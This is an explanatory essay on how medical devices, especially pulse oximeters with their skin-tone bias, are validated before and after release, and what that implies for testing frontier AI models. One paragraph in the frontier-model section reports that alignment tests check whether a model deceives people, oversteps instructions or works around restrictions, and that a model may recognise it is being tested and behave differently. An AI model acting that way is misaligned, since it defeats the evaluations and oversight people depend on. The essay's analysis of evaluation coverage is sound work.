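# What medical device validation failures teach about testing AI models before and after release

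## How medical devices and AI models are cleared for release

A pulse oximeter is a small clip, usually for the finger, that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying by shining light through the skin. Nurses, doctors and people at home use it to detect low oxygen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, judges an oximeter mainly by its overall error across the people in a test. An oximeter can stay within the FDA's limit and still miss low oxygen more often in patients with darker skin. The overall error accurately describes the test participants as a group, but the device is then used on everyone.

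Pre-deployment evaluation, the testing done to inform a release decision, always covers fewer people and situations than later use will. Device regulators have dealt with this gap since the 1970s, while developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable today, have dealt with it for only a few years. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Aboy and Minssen explain that testing a device before sale establishes a baseline for safety and effectiveness, and testing it after sale supplies real-world data for correcting that baseline. The baseline's value depends on what the regulator required, which in the United States varies greatly from one device to the next.

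### Risk classes and routes to market

The FDA has sorted about 1,700 generic types of medical device into three classes, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors and exam gloves, pose the least risk and are subject only to general controls, which apply to nearly every device. Under these controls, makers must register with the FDA, list their products, follow good manufacturing practice and report adverse events. About 74% of Class I devices need no review before sale. Class II devices, such as dialysis equipment and many catheters, can also be subject to special controls, which are usually specific to the device type. Examples in the FDA's *Regulatory Controls* include performance standards, patient registries and special labeling. Class III devices, such as mechanical heart valves and implantable infusion pumps, support or sustain life,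 matter greatly in preventing harm to health, or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

A new type of device starts in Class III by default. Its maker can move it to a lower class through the 510(k) route, by showing that it is similar to a device already in that class, or through the De Novo route, by persuading the FDA that its type belongs there. A device that can take neither route needs premarket approval (PMA).

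Nearly all devices that the FDA clears or approves go through 510(k), a process named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) counted 28,246 devices that the FDA cleared this way between 2008 and 2017, and 310 original devices that it approved through premarket approval (PMA). In a 510(k), the maker notifies the FDA at least 90 days before marketing a device and compares it to a predicate, an earlier, legally marketed device. The FDA then decides whether the two are "substantially equivalent".

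The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) sets out the legal test. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics or, if its materials, design, energy source or other features differ significantly, its maker must show that it is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device and that the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. In the agency's example, the maker of a home blood glucose meter cites an existing meter with the same purpose. The technology differs somewhat but raises no different questions, so the decision depends on performance. The maker compares the new meter's readings with those of a well-validated laboratory instrument, as the predicate's maker did. If the new meter comes as close to the laboratory values as the old one, the FDA finds the two equivalent.

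A finding of equivalence compares a new device with an existing one, the predicate. The FDA relies in part on its earlier judgment of the predicate, which may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. By law, the agency may request only the minimum information needed to support a finding of equivalence. Dubin and colleagues note that 510(k) applications frequently rest on bench tests and descriptive analysis, with no clinical trial. In *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, the FDA responds that safety and effectiveness underlie every equivalence decision, that submissions include clinical data where appropriate, and that the average submission has more than doubled in length since 2009, to over 1,000 pages. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks clearance is a formality, but it doesn't tell a doctor which patients the maker tested the device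 on.

The De Novo route is for low- to moderate-risk devices that have no predicate, so the maker has to support the device with evidence about the device itself. In *De Novo Classification Request*, the FDA asks for bench and other laboratory data, clinical data where applicable, and a comparison of probable benefits and risks. Granting the request creates a new device type, and the device can then serve as a predicate for later ones. If the FDA declines the request, the device stays in Class III and off the market.

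PMA is the most demanding route. The application contains laboratory studies and clinical investigations, including tabulated data from every individual subject, and the FDA must find enough valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. A device can meet this standard and still have a subgroup failure, which is markedly worse performance in one part of the users or cases. The FDA's *PMA Clinical Studies* defines effectiveness as clinically significant results "in a significant portion of the target population", which can leave out many people. The same page tells applicants to discuss differences by sex, race, ethnicity or age in their analysis and to include them in the labeling, but a study with few members of a group will find few differences to report.

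Device approvals can also rest on weak trials. Dubin and colleagues cite an earlier review in which only 27% of the studies supporting approved cardiovascular devices were randomized and 14% used any blinding. Makers also keep changing approved devices through supplements to the original PMA, often with weak clinical data or none. Published medians range from 6.5 to 50 supplements per device, so the product on sale may differ noticeably from the one in the trial.

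The FDA uses a different term for each route, clearing a device under 510(k), granting a De Novo request and approving a PMA. Under the federal rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, clearance "does not in any way denote official approval of the device", and a company that implies official approval is misbranding its product. Pulse oximeters and most AI products that analyze medical images are cleared devices.

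### Intended use, labeling and recalls

Under every route, regulators assess whether a device works for its intended use, so the definition of that phrase matters a good deal. Intended use is the device's general purpose or function. Indications for use are narrower and specify the disease or condition and the patients. A scalpel's intended use is to cut tissue, and "for making incisions in the cornea" is an indication. The eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* defines intended use as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for the labeling. Their claims, their advertising or the product's design can show that intent. In law, a company does not intend another use merely because it knows doctors are using its device that way.

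For a 510(k), the FDA determines a device's intended use from its proposed labeling. Labeling includes the label on the container and any other written, printed or graphic material that appears on the device or its packaging or comes with the device, such as the instructions.

The FDA treats a new indication as a new intended use only when it raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, so that the device can no longer be meaningfully compared with its predicate. One of the FDA's examples is a surgical device cleared for destroying heart tissue, whose maker later wanted to market it for treating atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. The hardware was similar, but treating the disorder takes an extensive maze-like pattern of lesions. This brings risks that were not considered in the original clearance, so the FDA required a PMA. A change of patient population (adults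 to children, say) or of setting (hospital to home) also calls for a closer look, but neither automatically counts as a new intended use. A device can therefore be used on people quite unlike those in its original test while its intended use stays the same.

When a marketed device turns out to be defective or a risk to health, and violates the law the FDA enforces, its maker usually recalls it voluntarily. The word misleads a little. The FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* counts corrections as well as removals, so a recall may mean new labeling or adjusted settings while the device stays in use. The FDA then assigns a class according to the danger:

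- **Class I:** a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious health consequences or death.
- **Class II:** possible temporary or medically reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm.
- **Class III:** harm to health is unlikely.

Recall classes are numbered in the opposite order to device classes, so a Class I recall is the most serious kind, even though a Class I device is among the safest.

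Recall rates are a poor way to compare the routes. Dubin and colleagues followed their devices through 2019 and estimated a 32.0% chance of recall within nine years for PMA devices, against 12.6% for 510(k) devices. For Class I recalls, the figures were 5.8% and 0.9%. The difference is poor evidence that clinical trials make devices worse, because PMA devices are high-risk by definition and more often face follow-up studies that reveal problems. A low recall rate also doesn't show that a device works for everyone. An oximeter that meets its accuracy limit but does worse on some patients may not violate any rule, which would leave no grounds for a recall.

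### How a frontier model reaches the public

Some AI systems are medical devices and go through the routes above, but a frontier model sold as a general assistant does not. Its developer tests it, usually in several successive versions, while training and safety work continue.

Capability tests measure what the model can do. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems in programming, mathematics or science with answers that a program can grade. Others test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network, helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out AI research without human help. For these, testers often turn off the model's safeguards to find the upper limit of what it can do. The tested configuration (the exact version, settings, tools and safeguards) then differs from the one customers will get.

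In alignment tests, staff put the model in simulated situations, such as working as an assistant with access to a company's files, and watch whether it deceives people, oversteps its instructions or works around a restriction. Unlike a glucose meter, the model may recognize that it is probably being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and may then behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

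Developers also ask experts from inside and outside the company to attack the model, which is called adversarial testing or red-teaming. A biologist or a security specialist, for example, spends days trying to get the model to help with something harmful. Because the experts look for weak points rather than sample ordinary use, they can show that a failure is possible but reveal little about how often users will encounter it.

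The developer then compares the results with its safety framework, a policy it has written that sets out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards it commits to at each. If the company releases the model, it normally publishes a system card, a long document describing the tests, their results and the safeguards. This process resembles a PMA more than a 510(k) in that much of the evidence concerns the new model itself. However, the company that built the model, rather than a regulator, decides whether to release it. The company also writes the standard and runs most of the tests.

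Governments have considered regulating AI models more like medical devices. In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president, wrote in *Food and Drug Regulation* that premarket notification modeled on the FDA's could be instructive for limited-risk AI systems, but would probably burden developers and might slow them down. As of December 2026 the United States has no general requirement that an agency clear a frontier model before release. The federal government seeks early access to the most capable models under formally voluntary arrangements, but it has more influence than that suggests because it can also restrict a model using powers designed for other purposes, such as export controls. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some models before release by agreement with their developers. The European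 Union's AI Act goes further by requiring the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them adversarially and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require approval before release either.

### Coverage

The coverage of an evaluation is the share and kinds of real use that it gives evidence about. Coverage depends on the evaluation population, which is the people, cases, conditions and settings included in the test. For both medical devices and AI models, a test result alone does not show how much of later use it applies to.

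Suppose real use is divided into kinds, and let w(i) be the share that belongs to kind i. Let T be the set of kinds about which the evaluation gives evidence. Coverage is the list T together with its total share C, the sum of w(i) over the kinds in T. The list matters as well as the total, because a kind that makes up a thousandth of real use barely changes C but may be the one in which people die.

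Accuracy is how well a system did on the cases evaluators tested, test size is the number of those cases, and coverage is the share of real use they represent. Neither accuracy nor test size determines coverage. Suppose 70% of a thermometer's readings in real use are of adults, 20% of children and 10% of newborns. The maker takes 500 test readings, all of adults, and 98% fall within the permitted error, so accuracy is 98% and coverage is 70%. Taking 5,000 adult readings instead would shrink the standard error of the 98% from about 0.6 percentage points to 0.2, but coverage would stay at 70%. With no evidence about children and newborns, the thermometer's true success rate across all its use could be anywhere from 68.6%, if it always fails on them, to 98.6%, if it never does.

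A frontier model's score on 10,000 programming problems has the same limits. It may be a precise estimate of how the model performs on similar problems, but it gives no direct evidence about how the model answers a frightened patient.

Coverage also depends on how uses are grouped. Testing an oximeter on adults of every age could cover all adult use if patients are grouped by age, but much less of it if they are grouped by skin tone.

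## Who is in the test: pulse oximeters and skin tone

The people a device is tested on can differ from its later users in who they are, how healthy they are and the conditions under which they use it. Pulse oximeters have had all three problems. Companies test them on healthy volunteers, most of them light-skinned, but the users include people of every skin tone, and many are critically ill. The volunteers also lie fairly still in a laboratory with a correctly placed sensor, while a person at home may have cold fingers, nail polish or a shaking hand.

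### How an oximeter estimates oxygen

Hemoglobin is the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen, and oxygen saturation is the percentage of hemoglobin carrying it. Most people's readings fall between 95% and 100%, and doctors generally treat a reading below 90–92% as low, according to BMJ Group's *Home fingertip oxygen monitors less accurate for people with darker skin tones*. The most reliable way to measure saturation is to draw blood from an artery and analyze it in a machine called a co-oximeter. A pulse oximeter estimates the same quantity without a needle, in four steps:

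1. Two light-emitting diodes (LEDs) shine red and infrared light through the finger onto a sensor. Hemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared and lets more of the red through. Hemoglobin without oxygen does the opposite.
2. Each heartbeat pushes fresh arterial blood into the finger, which slightly changes how much light gets through. For each color, the device divides this change by the average amount of light reaching the sensor. The division cancels out anything that blocks a constant share of the light, such as bone.
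3. The device divides the red result by the infrared result to get a ratio, R. In symbols, R = (change in red ÷ average red) ÷ (change in infrared ÷ average infrared).
4. It converts the ratio into a reading with a formula of the form *reading = C1 − C2 × R*. The manufacturer sets the two constants by testing volunteers and comparing their ratios with their blood samples.

A lower ratio gives a higher reading. With constants of 110 and 25, for example, a ratio of 0.6 gives a reading of 95% and a ratio of 0.8 gives 90%.

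Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, doesn't cancel out in the second step because it absorbs an LED's light unevenly, as Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) explain in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*. A red LED emits a band of wavelengths, typically more than 20 nanometers wide, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. The light that gets past the melanin is therefore shifted toward longer wavelengths, where blood with oxygen and blood without it look more alike. This shift lowers the ratio. If the ratio fell from 0.80 to 0.76 in the example above, the reading would rise from 90% to 91% with no change in the patient's blood.

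Light skin contains melanin too, so the constants already allow for some of this shift. About 85% of the volunteers in a typical calibration have light skin, so people with much darker skin tend to get readings that are too high. Benner and colleagues point out that calibrating mostly on dark-skinned people would instead give light-skinned patients readings that are too low and more false alarms. Testing a wider range of people can reveal the error, but removing it may take a different light source. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a small pilot study, found that the gap in readings between dark and light skin grew as oxygen fell with LEDs, but almost disappeared with a laser, which emits a much narrower band of wavelengths.

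Specialists at the University of California, San Francisco consider the causes of the bias not fully understood, according to *Bias in measuring blood oxygen in patients with dark skin* (Abrams, 2025), a comment to the FDA for the consumer group Public Citizen. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) gives a simpler explanation, that melanin and oxygen-carrying hemoglobin both absorb red light.

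### Early warnings

Researchers noticed the error long before regulators acted on it. In 1990 Jubran and Tobin compared oximeter readings with blood samples from intensive care patients on ventilators. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists 29 Black and 25 White patients in their study, and another review, *Skin Pigmentation Influence on Pulse Oximetry Accuracy*, reports inaccurate readings in the dark-skinned patients. A year later Zeballos and Weisman tested oximeters on Black volunteers during exercise and at low oxygen. Abrams places their work at the start of a growing body of evidence that the devices read too high on darker skin.

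Two laboratory studies provided more careful evidence. *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation* (2005) tested three oximeters on 11 people with dark skin and 10 with light skin, at oxygen saturations from 60% to 100%. The devices overestimated saturation more in the dark-skinned group, and the gap widened as saturation fell. *Dark skin decreases the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen saturation* (2007), by the same team, tested 36 people, including more women and a range of skin tones. According to the critical care site EMCrit, the second study replicated the first.

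One reason so little changed is that the evidence was limited and mixed. In a 1985 study of 31 "pigmented patients", an oximeter closely matched the blood samples. In another study, of 152 people, 15 of them Black, one of the two devices was more accurate in the Black patients. Laboratory studies of volunteers also disagreed. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review, includes four in which oximeters overestimated oxygen in people with dark skin and one in which they underestimated it. Across all study types, the review rated 28 of its 44 studies as being at high risk of bias.

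The pattern of the error probably mattered too, because it was largest at very low saturations, when a patient is usually visibly ill and already under treatment. A doctor could reasonably have thought it made little difference to care. A nurse could not notice a reading three points too high without drawing arterial blood at the same moment, and the problem reports that hospitals sent to the FDA did not reveal the error either.

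### The 2013 test rule

The FDA did eventually respond. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* (2013), a guidance document for companies seeking 510(k) clearance, recommends comparing each device with arterial blood samples in a study that includes:

- 10 or more healthy people who vary in age and sex;
- 200 or more paired readings, each consisting of an oximeter value and a simultaneous blood value;
- a range of skin pigmentations, with at least two darkly pigmented people or 15% of the group, whichever is larger.

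For an ordinary finger clip, the root-mean-square error over all these pairs should typically be no more than 3.0 percentage points at saturations from 70% to 100%. The guidance sets no separate limit for the darkly pigmented participants. It is non-binding, so a company may propose another method.

The 15% minimum for darkly pigmented participants, rounded up, means two people in a group of ten and three in a group of 20. FDA's *Review of Pulse Oximeters and Factors that can Impact their Accuracy* (2022), a briefing for an advisory committee, explains that the agency took the 15% from census figures on race, which don't show the distribution of skin tones. The guidance doesn't recommend a method for deciding who counts as darkly pigmented.

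Two people are too few to measure an error of this size. If an oximeter's average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the average for two people has a standard error of about 1.1 points (1.5 divided by the square root of 2), even if the company takes hundreds of readings from each. That is about as large as the effect of dark skin, which later studies put at roughly one point. A company could follow the rule exactly and still be unable to reliably distinguish that effect from errors particular to its two volunteers.

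There are good reasons to use volunteers, though. Researchers can have a healthy adult breathe air with less and less oxygen, hold the saturation steady at each level, and draw blood from an arterial catheter at the moment of each reading. This gives a clean comparison across the whole range, including low levels that would be unethical to induce in a sick patient. Hospital patients provide far fewer low readings, at unpredictable times, while their condition and treatment are changing. Volunteer studies also revealed the skin-tone error in 2005 and 2007, when researchers recruited enough dark-skinned people to look for it. The 2013 rule was weak mostly because it required too few dark-skinned volunteers.

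Testing more healthy volunteers, however, would still not show how well oximeters work on sick patients. The FDA sampled 44 oximeter submissions from 2000 to 2020 and found that every study required participants to be healthy. The median study had 12 people, and half of the studies excluded people with specified conditions such as high blood pressure or heart disease. Doctors then use the cleared devices to guide treatment for patients with sepsis, cardiac arrest and respiratory failure, many of them on drugs that alter blood flow. The agency acknowledged that applying results from healthy people to these patients "remains a challenge". As of 2022, it had cleared oximeters to measure oxygen saturation but had not cleared any on the US market to diagnose low oxygen, although doctors use them for that.

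Weak blood flow makes the skin-tone error worse. *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry* (2024) lowered participants' oxygen under controlled conditions and measured how often oximeters read 92–96% when the true saturation was under 88%. When blood flow in the finger was weak, this happened 1.1% of the time in people with light skin, 8.2% in people with medium skin and 21.1% in people with dark skin. Under the 2013 guidance, a company can support a claim that its device works at low blood flow with a bench test that uses an electronic tester instead of human skin. A device could pass that test and the volunteer study without anyone having tried it on a dark-skinned person with weak blood flow.

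### What companies disclosed

It is hard to know how closely manufacturers followed even this modest rule. Ferryman and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University searched 767 public clearance summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin color, according to the trade magazine Sleep Review. At least one term appeared in 17 of 412 summaries (4.1%) from 1996 to 2012, 12 of 87 (13.8%) from 2013 to 2015, and 67 of 268 (25.0%) from 2016 to 2024. The summaries that mentioned skin often described participants only as "dark" or "light".

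A company may have tested people with dark skin even if its public summary doesn't mention skin tone. The FDA has the complete submissions, and in its own sample, 21 of the 22 studies submitted after the guidance classified participants' skin pigmentation, compared with 11 of 22 before it. Companies may have given the agency information that they left out of the public summary. But a study can classify skin tone without recruiting enough people with dark skin, and a hospital choosing an oximeter sees only what is public. Only six of the 22 later devices had labeling that listed darker skin as a factor that could affect accuracy.

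### Evidence from hospital records

The issue drew wide attention in December 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used records of oximeter readings and arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of each other. One cohort consisted of 1,333 White and 276 Black adults who received extra oxygen at the university's hospital between January and July 2020. The other consisted of 7,342 White and 1,050 Black patients in intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015.

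The team counted how often the blood sample showed a saturation below 88% when the oximeter read 92–96%, a range many doctors would find acceptable. In the Michigan cohort, this hidden low oxygen occurred in 88 of 749 readings from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from White patients (3.6%). In the larger cohort, the rates were 17.0% and 6.2%. Adjusting the Michigan results for age, sex and the state of patients' circulation barely changed them.

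Healio's *Accurate pulse oximetry ‘challenging’ in critically ill patients; skin pigmentation a factor* (2025) reports that Carolyn Hendrickson, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, credits the letter with prompting more research in two years than the previous two decades had produced. Much of that research supports the letter's findings. Abrams cites a 2024 analysis by Parr and colleagues, which pooled 15 studies covering 207,464 patients and found that Black patients were 67% more likely than White patients to have low oxygen that the oximeter missed.

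These studies have weaknesses. A sick patient's oxygen can change in ten minutes. The records often don't show which model of oximeter the hospital used. They rarely include skin tone either, so researchers have relied on recorded race, which the FDA calls an inaccurate proxy. *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* notes that skin tone varies widely within a racial category. Sorting people by race puts some of them in the wrong group for a study of skin, which by itself would tend to make the gap look smaller. But race can also be associated with differences in illness and care, which could make the gap look either larger or smaller. Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, found that staff took arterial blood in 5.6% of White patients'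 hospital encounters but 2.8% of Black patients'. If doctors waited until Black patients were sicker before ordering the test, the two groups in the records would not be comparable.

The FDA also warned about comparing patients who have the same reading. If low oxygen is more common in one group, a larger share of that group's patients with a given reading will be hidden cases, even when the device is equally accurate for everyone. For example, an oximeter might read 92–96% for 20% of patients whose oxygen is truly low and for 40% of all others, whatever their race. Among patients with that reading, about 11% (4 in 36) would be hidden cases in a group where 20% have low oxygen, compared with about 3% (1 in 39) in a group where 5% do. An unbiased device could therefore produce a gap like Michigan's, but low oxygen would have to be four times as common in one group as in the other.

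### Studies that measured skin

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing patients with the same true saturation and measuring their skin directly. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) did both in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They tested five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service had given people to use at home during the COVID-19 pandemic. The participants were 903 adults on ventilators in 24 intensive care units, and the study deliberately overrepresented people with darker skin. Staff put two of the devices on the patient's hand, noted the readings and immediately drew arterial blood, which produced 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood readings. A spectrophotometer, an instrument that measures color, recorded the skin tone on the back of the hand.

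At the same true saturation, all five devices read higher on dark skin than on light skin, by an average of 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points. The effect on diagnosis was much larger. The health service had told people at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower. The researchers estimated how often each device would miss a true saturation of 92% or less by reading above 94%. The estimated miss rates across the five devices ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% for a typical patient with light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for a typical patient with dark skin.

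The choice of device also mattered a great deal. The best oximeter missed far fewer cases on dark skin than the worst one missed on light skin. Because the oximeters read higher on darker skin, they missed more cases of low oxygen but also raised fewer false alarms. Martin and colleagues reject what they call the "simplistic view" that oximeters just work worse on darker skin. All five tended to read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high, so the upward shift on darker skin made low-oxygen readings less accurate and high-oxygen readings more accurate.

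The devices were for people at home, but this study tested them on critically ill patients, the opposite mismatch from the FDA's healthy volunteers. Poor blood flow in the patients' fingers may have exaggerated the skin-tone effect. Only 16% of the blood samples showed a saturation of 92% or less. The results are strong evidence that these devices work differently on different skin tones, but weaker evidence about how many cases they missed in people's homes.

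Hendrickson's team ran EquiOx, a study that collected 1,760 paired observations from 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco and measured their skin color with a spectrophotometer. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) reports that the typical reading was too low in every skin-tone group, with a median error of −1.7 percentage points. A reading that is too low is usually the safer mistake because it prompts staff to check on the patient. But the error was about half a point smaller in patients with dark skin, which Hendrickson described to Healio as "less protection". The oximeter read too high in a fifth of observations, and dark skin and Black race were among the factors that made this error more likely.

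The two studies are fairly consistent. The median saturation in EquiOx was 98%, and the devices in the English study also read too low in that range. Hendrickson suggested that the differences probably grow at lower saturations, which could explain why hospital records showed a bigger problem. EquiOx alone can't confirm this because few of its patients had low oxygen.

Some oximeters may avoid the problem. Sleep Review reported that the manufacturer Masimo had announced a study of 50 critically ill patients of varying skin tones, which found no cases of hidden low oxygen with its device. That result is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, and the uncertainty is greater for the dark-skinned patients in the study. A trial with 502 patients is planned.

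### Harm to patients

Wong and colleagues examined the first arterial blood sample from each of 87,971 hospital encounters and found hidden low oxygen in 6.8% of Black patients, 6.0% of Hispanic patients, 4.9% of White patients and 4.8% of Asian patients. They defined it more broadly than the Michigan team, as an oximeter reading of 88% or more with a true saturation below 88%. Among Black patients, about 21% of those with hidden low oxygen died in the hospital, compared with about 15% of those without it. Among White patients, the figures were 26% and 15%. Hidden low oxygen was still associated with higher mortality after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness.

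The oximeter should not be blamed for the whole difference. Wong and colleagues included only readings of 88% or more, so every patient in their analysis with low oxygen counted as a hidden case. They were therefore comparing patients with low oxygen to patients without it, and low oxygen is dangerous whether or not anyone detects it. To isolate the harm from a bad reading, researchers would need to compare missed cases with detected ones in otherwise similar patients.

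Evidence on treatment shows the device's own effect more directly. During the pandemic, hospitals used oximeter readings to help decide who needed extra oxygen and drugs such as dexamethasone and remdesivir. Abrams cites several observational studies from that period that linked oximeter errors to racial disparities in how long patients waited for these treatments. The studies identify a plausible way for faulty readings to cause deaths, since a patient whose reading stays above the treatment threshold waits longer for care, but they can't prove that this happened.

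## How an average hides a failing subgroup

The FDA's 2013 limit applies to an oximeter's root-mean-square error across all of its test readings. To calculate this error, a company subtracts the paired blood measurement from each oximeter reading, squares the differences, averages the squares and takes the square root. Most of the readings come from the majority group of participants, so a device that works well for that group can pass despite a large error in everyone else.

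### What the pooled error leaves out

Suppose the participants fall into groups. Let w(1) be the share of readings that comes from the first group and E(1) that group's own root-mean-square error, and so on for the others. The pooled squared error is then the weighted average of the groups' squared errors:

*E² = w(1) × E(1)² + w(2) × E(2)² + …*

In an invented example, ten people each contribute the same number of readings, and eight of them have an error of 2 percentage points. The device passes if the squared error, averaged over all readings, is at most 9, the square of a 3-point limit. The eight contribute 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 to that average, which leaves 5.8 for the other two. Those two supply a fifth of the readings, so their squared error can reach 5.8 ÷ 0.2 = 29. The device can therefore pass with an error of about 5.4 points for those two people, nearly three times the error for the other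 eight.

Recruiting more people from the affected group helps, but less than one might expect:

| Minority's share of readings | Largest error it can have before the device fails |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 points |
| 20% | 5.4 points |
| 25% | 4.9 points |
| 50% | 3.7 points |

Squaring also removes the direction of each error. If a patient's true saturation is 88%, a reading of 91% and a reading of 85% both add 9 to the sum, although the 91% reading is more dangerous.

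Even a separate root-mean-square error for each group can miss a dangerous difference, because squaring removes the sign of each error. The square of this measure equals the square of the group's average error plus the square of its spread (the standard deviation around that average). Suppose a pulse oximeter's errors have a spread of 2 points in both groups, but its readings average 1 point too high on dark skin and 1 point too low on light skin. Both groups then have the same root-mean-square error, about 2.2 points. Suppose also that the patients' true saturation is 92% and staff act on any reading of 94% or less. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the device will read above 94% for about 31% of the dark-skinned patients and 7% of the light-skinned ones.

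Martin and colleagues found much the same in the five home oximeters they tested. Root-mean-square error depended mostly on random scatter and did not vary consistently with skin tone, yet the devices missed low oxygen 2.3 to 7.1 times as often on dark skin. They criticize the current standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which many manufacturers follow, for relying on root-mean-square error alone. The standard requires readings from only ten people and doesn't specify their skin tones.

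### How many tests, and on whom

A better measure still needs enough data. Even a test with no failures at all leaves room for some. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So 1,000 trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 0.3%. If only ten of those trials involved a particular subgroup, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30%, as it is a little too high for such small numbers.)

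The formula assumes independent trials, and oximeter readings are not independent. A study takes many readings from each volunteer, and they all share the same skin, finger and circulation. If each person gives m readings, and the errors in any two of them have a correlation of r, then N readings carry about as much information about the average error as this many independent ones:

*N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)*

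The smallest study that meets the 2013 guidance has 200 readings from ten people, or 20 each. If readings from the same person have a correlation of 0.5 (an assumption for illustration), the divisor is 10.5, so the 200 readings give about as much information as 19 independent ones. The 40 readings from two darkly pigmented volunteers are equivalent to about four. Taking 2,000 readings from the same ten people would raise the total from about 19 to 20, while adding ten more people with 20 readings each would double it.

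Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find a failure in a small group. Suppose a failure affects 10% of the cases in a subgroup that makes up 1% of all cases. It then occurs once in 1,000 cases overall, and the chance that 1,000 random tests miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Testers who catch it will probably see only one or two failures, with little to suggest a common cause. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes about 3,000 random tests, but only 29 if every test comes from the affected subgroup. The same calculation applies to random samples of prompts for a general-purpose AI model.

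Testers can therefore save a great deal of work by deliberately oversampling small groups, as long as they know which groups to sample.

### Thirty-four oximeters, four standards

For *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025), researchers tested 34 common oximeters on healthy volunteers, at saturations from 70% to 100%, and compared the results with four standards. At least a quarter of each group of participants had dark skin. The new ISO and FDA rules were still in preparation, so the researchers used what the two organizations had shared about them. With 24 participants per device, the results were:

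| Standard | Devices that passed |
|---|---|
| ISO, 2017 (error of 4 points or less) | 28 of 34 |
| FDA, 2013 (error of 3 points or less) | 22 of 34 |
| Anticipated ISO (overall error and skin-tone gap) | 21 of 34 |
| Anticipated FDA (overall error and skin-tone gap) | 1 of 34 |

The researchers also simulated the tests with different participants. Eighteen of the 34 devices could pass or fail depending on who was in the group, so an oximeter that failed might have passed if the company had recruited a different 24 people.

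Only 11 of the 34 read higher on dark skin than on light skin across the full range of saturations. In an earlier laboratory study, *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, nine of the 11 devices performed worse in the participants with the darkest skin than in those with the lightest. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because a device can perform worse without reading higher. The earlier study also found that a common visual scale often labeled people as darkly pigmented when an instrument did not. A company that relies on such a scale could fill its quota of dark-skinned volunteers with people whose skin is only moderately dark.

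Price is a weak guide to an oximeter's accuracy. Abrams reviewed test results from the University of California, San Francisco, for 33 oximeters costing between $10 and $5,999. Their errors ranged from 1.4 to 7.75 points, and some cheap devices were as accurate as expensive ones.

### The FDA's 2025 draft

Only one of the 34 devices passed under the anticipated FDA criteria, but this may reflect the size of the test more than the performance of the other 33. In January 2025 the FDA proposed replacing its 2013 guidance with *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which recommends a test with at least 150 healthy adults and 3,000 paired readings. Staff would use the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades, to sort participants into light (1–4), medium (5–7) and dark (8–10) groups, each with at least a quarter of the participants. They would also measure skin color with an instrument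 and convert the result into an angle, which is higher for lighter skin. At least half of the dark group would need an angle of −50° or lower, so a company couldn't fill that group with people near its lighter edge.

A device would have to meet three criteria:

- **Overall accuracy:** a root-mean-square error below 3 points.
- **Gap between groups:** a difference in average error between any two skin-tone groups of less than 3.5 points at saturations of 70–85%, and less than 1.5 points above 85%.
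- **Gap by measured color:** the same two limits for a 100-degree difference in the skin-color angle where the sensor sits.

The second and third criteria use average error, which keeps the sign of each error, so they can detect errors in opposite directions that a root-mean-square figure hides. The company must also show that it meets each criterion with statistical significance. In practice, the whole 95% confidence interval has to be within the limit, so a good device can fail in a small study because the estimate is too uncertain.

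Suppose a device's average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 24 participants in three equal groups, the confidence interval for the gap between two groups extends about 1.5 points either side of the estimate. Even a device with no true gap would meet the 1.5-point limit only if its measured gap was almost exactly zero. With 150 participants, the interval extends about 0.6 points either side, so the device could pass with a measured gap of up to 0.9 points. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* found that more devices passed with larger groups, which suggests that many of the failures resulted from too little data.

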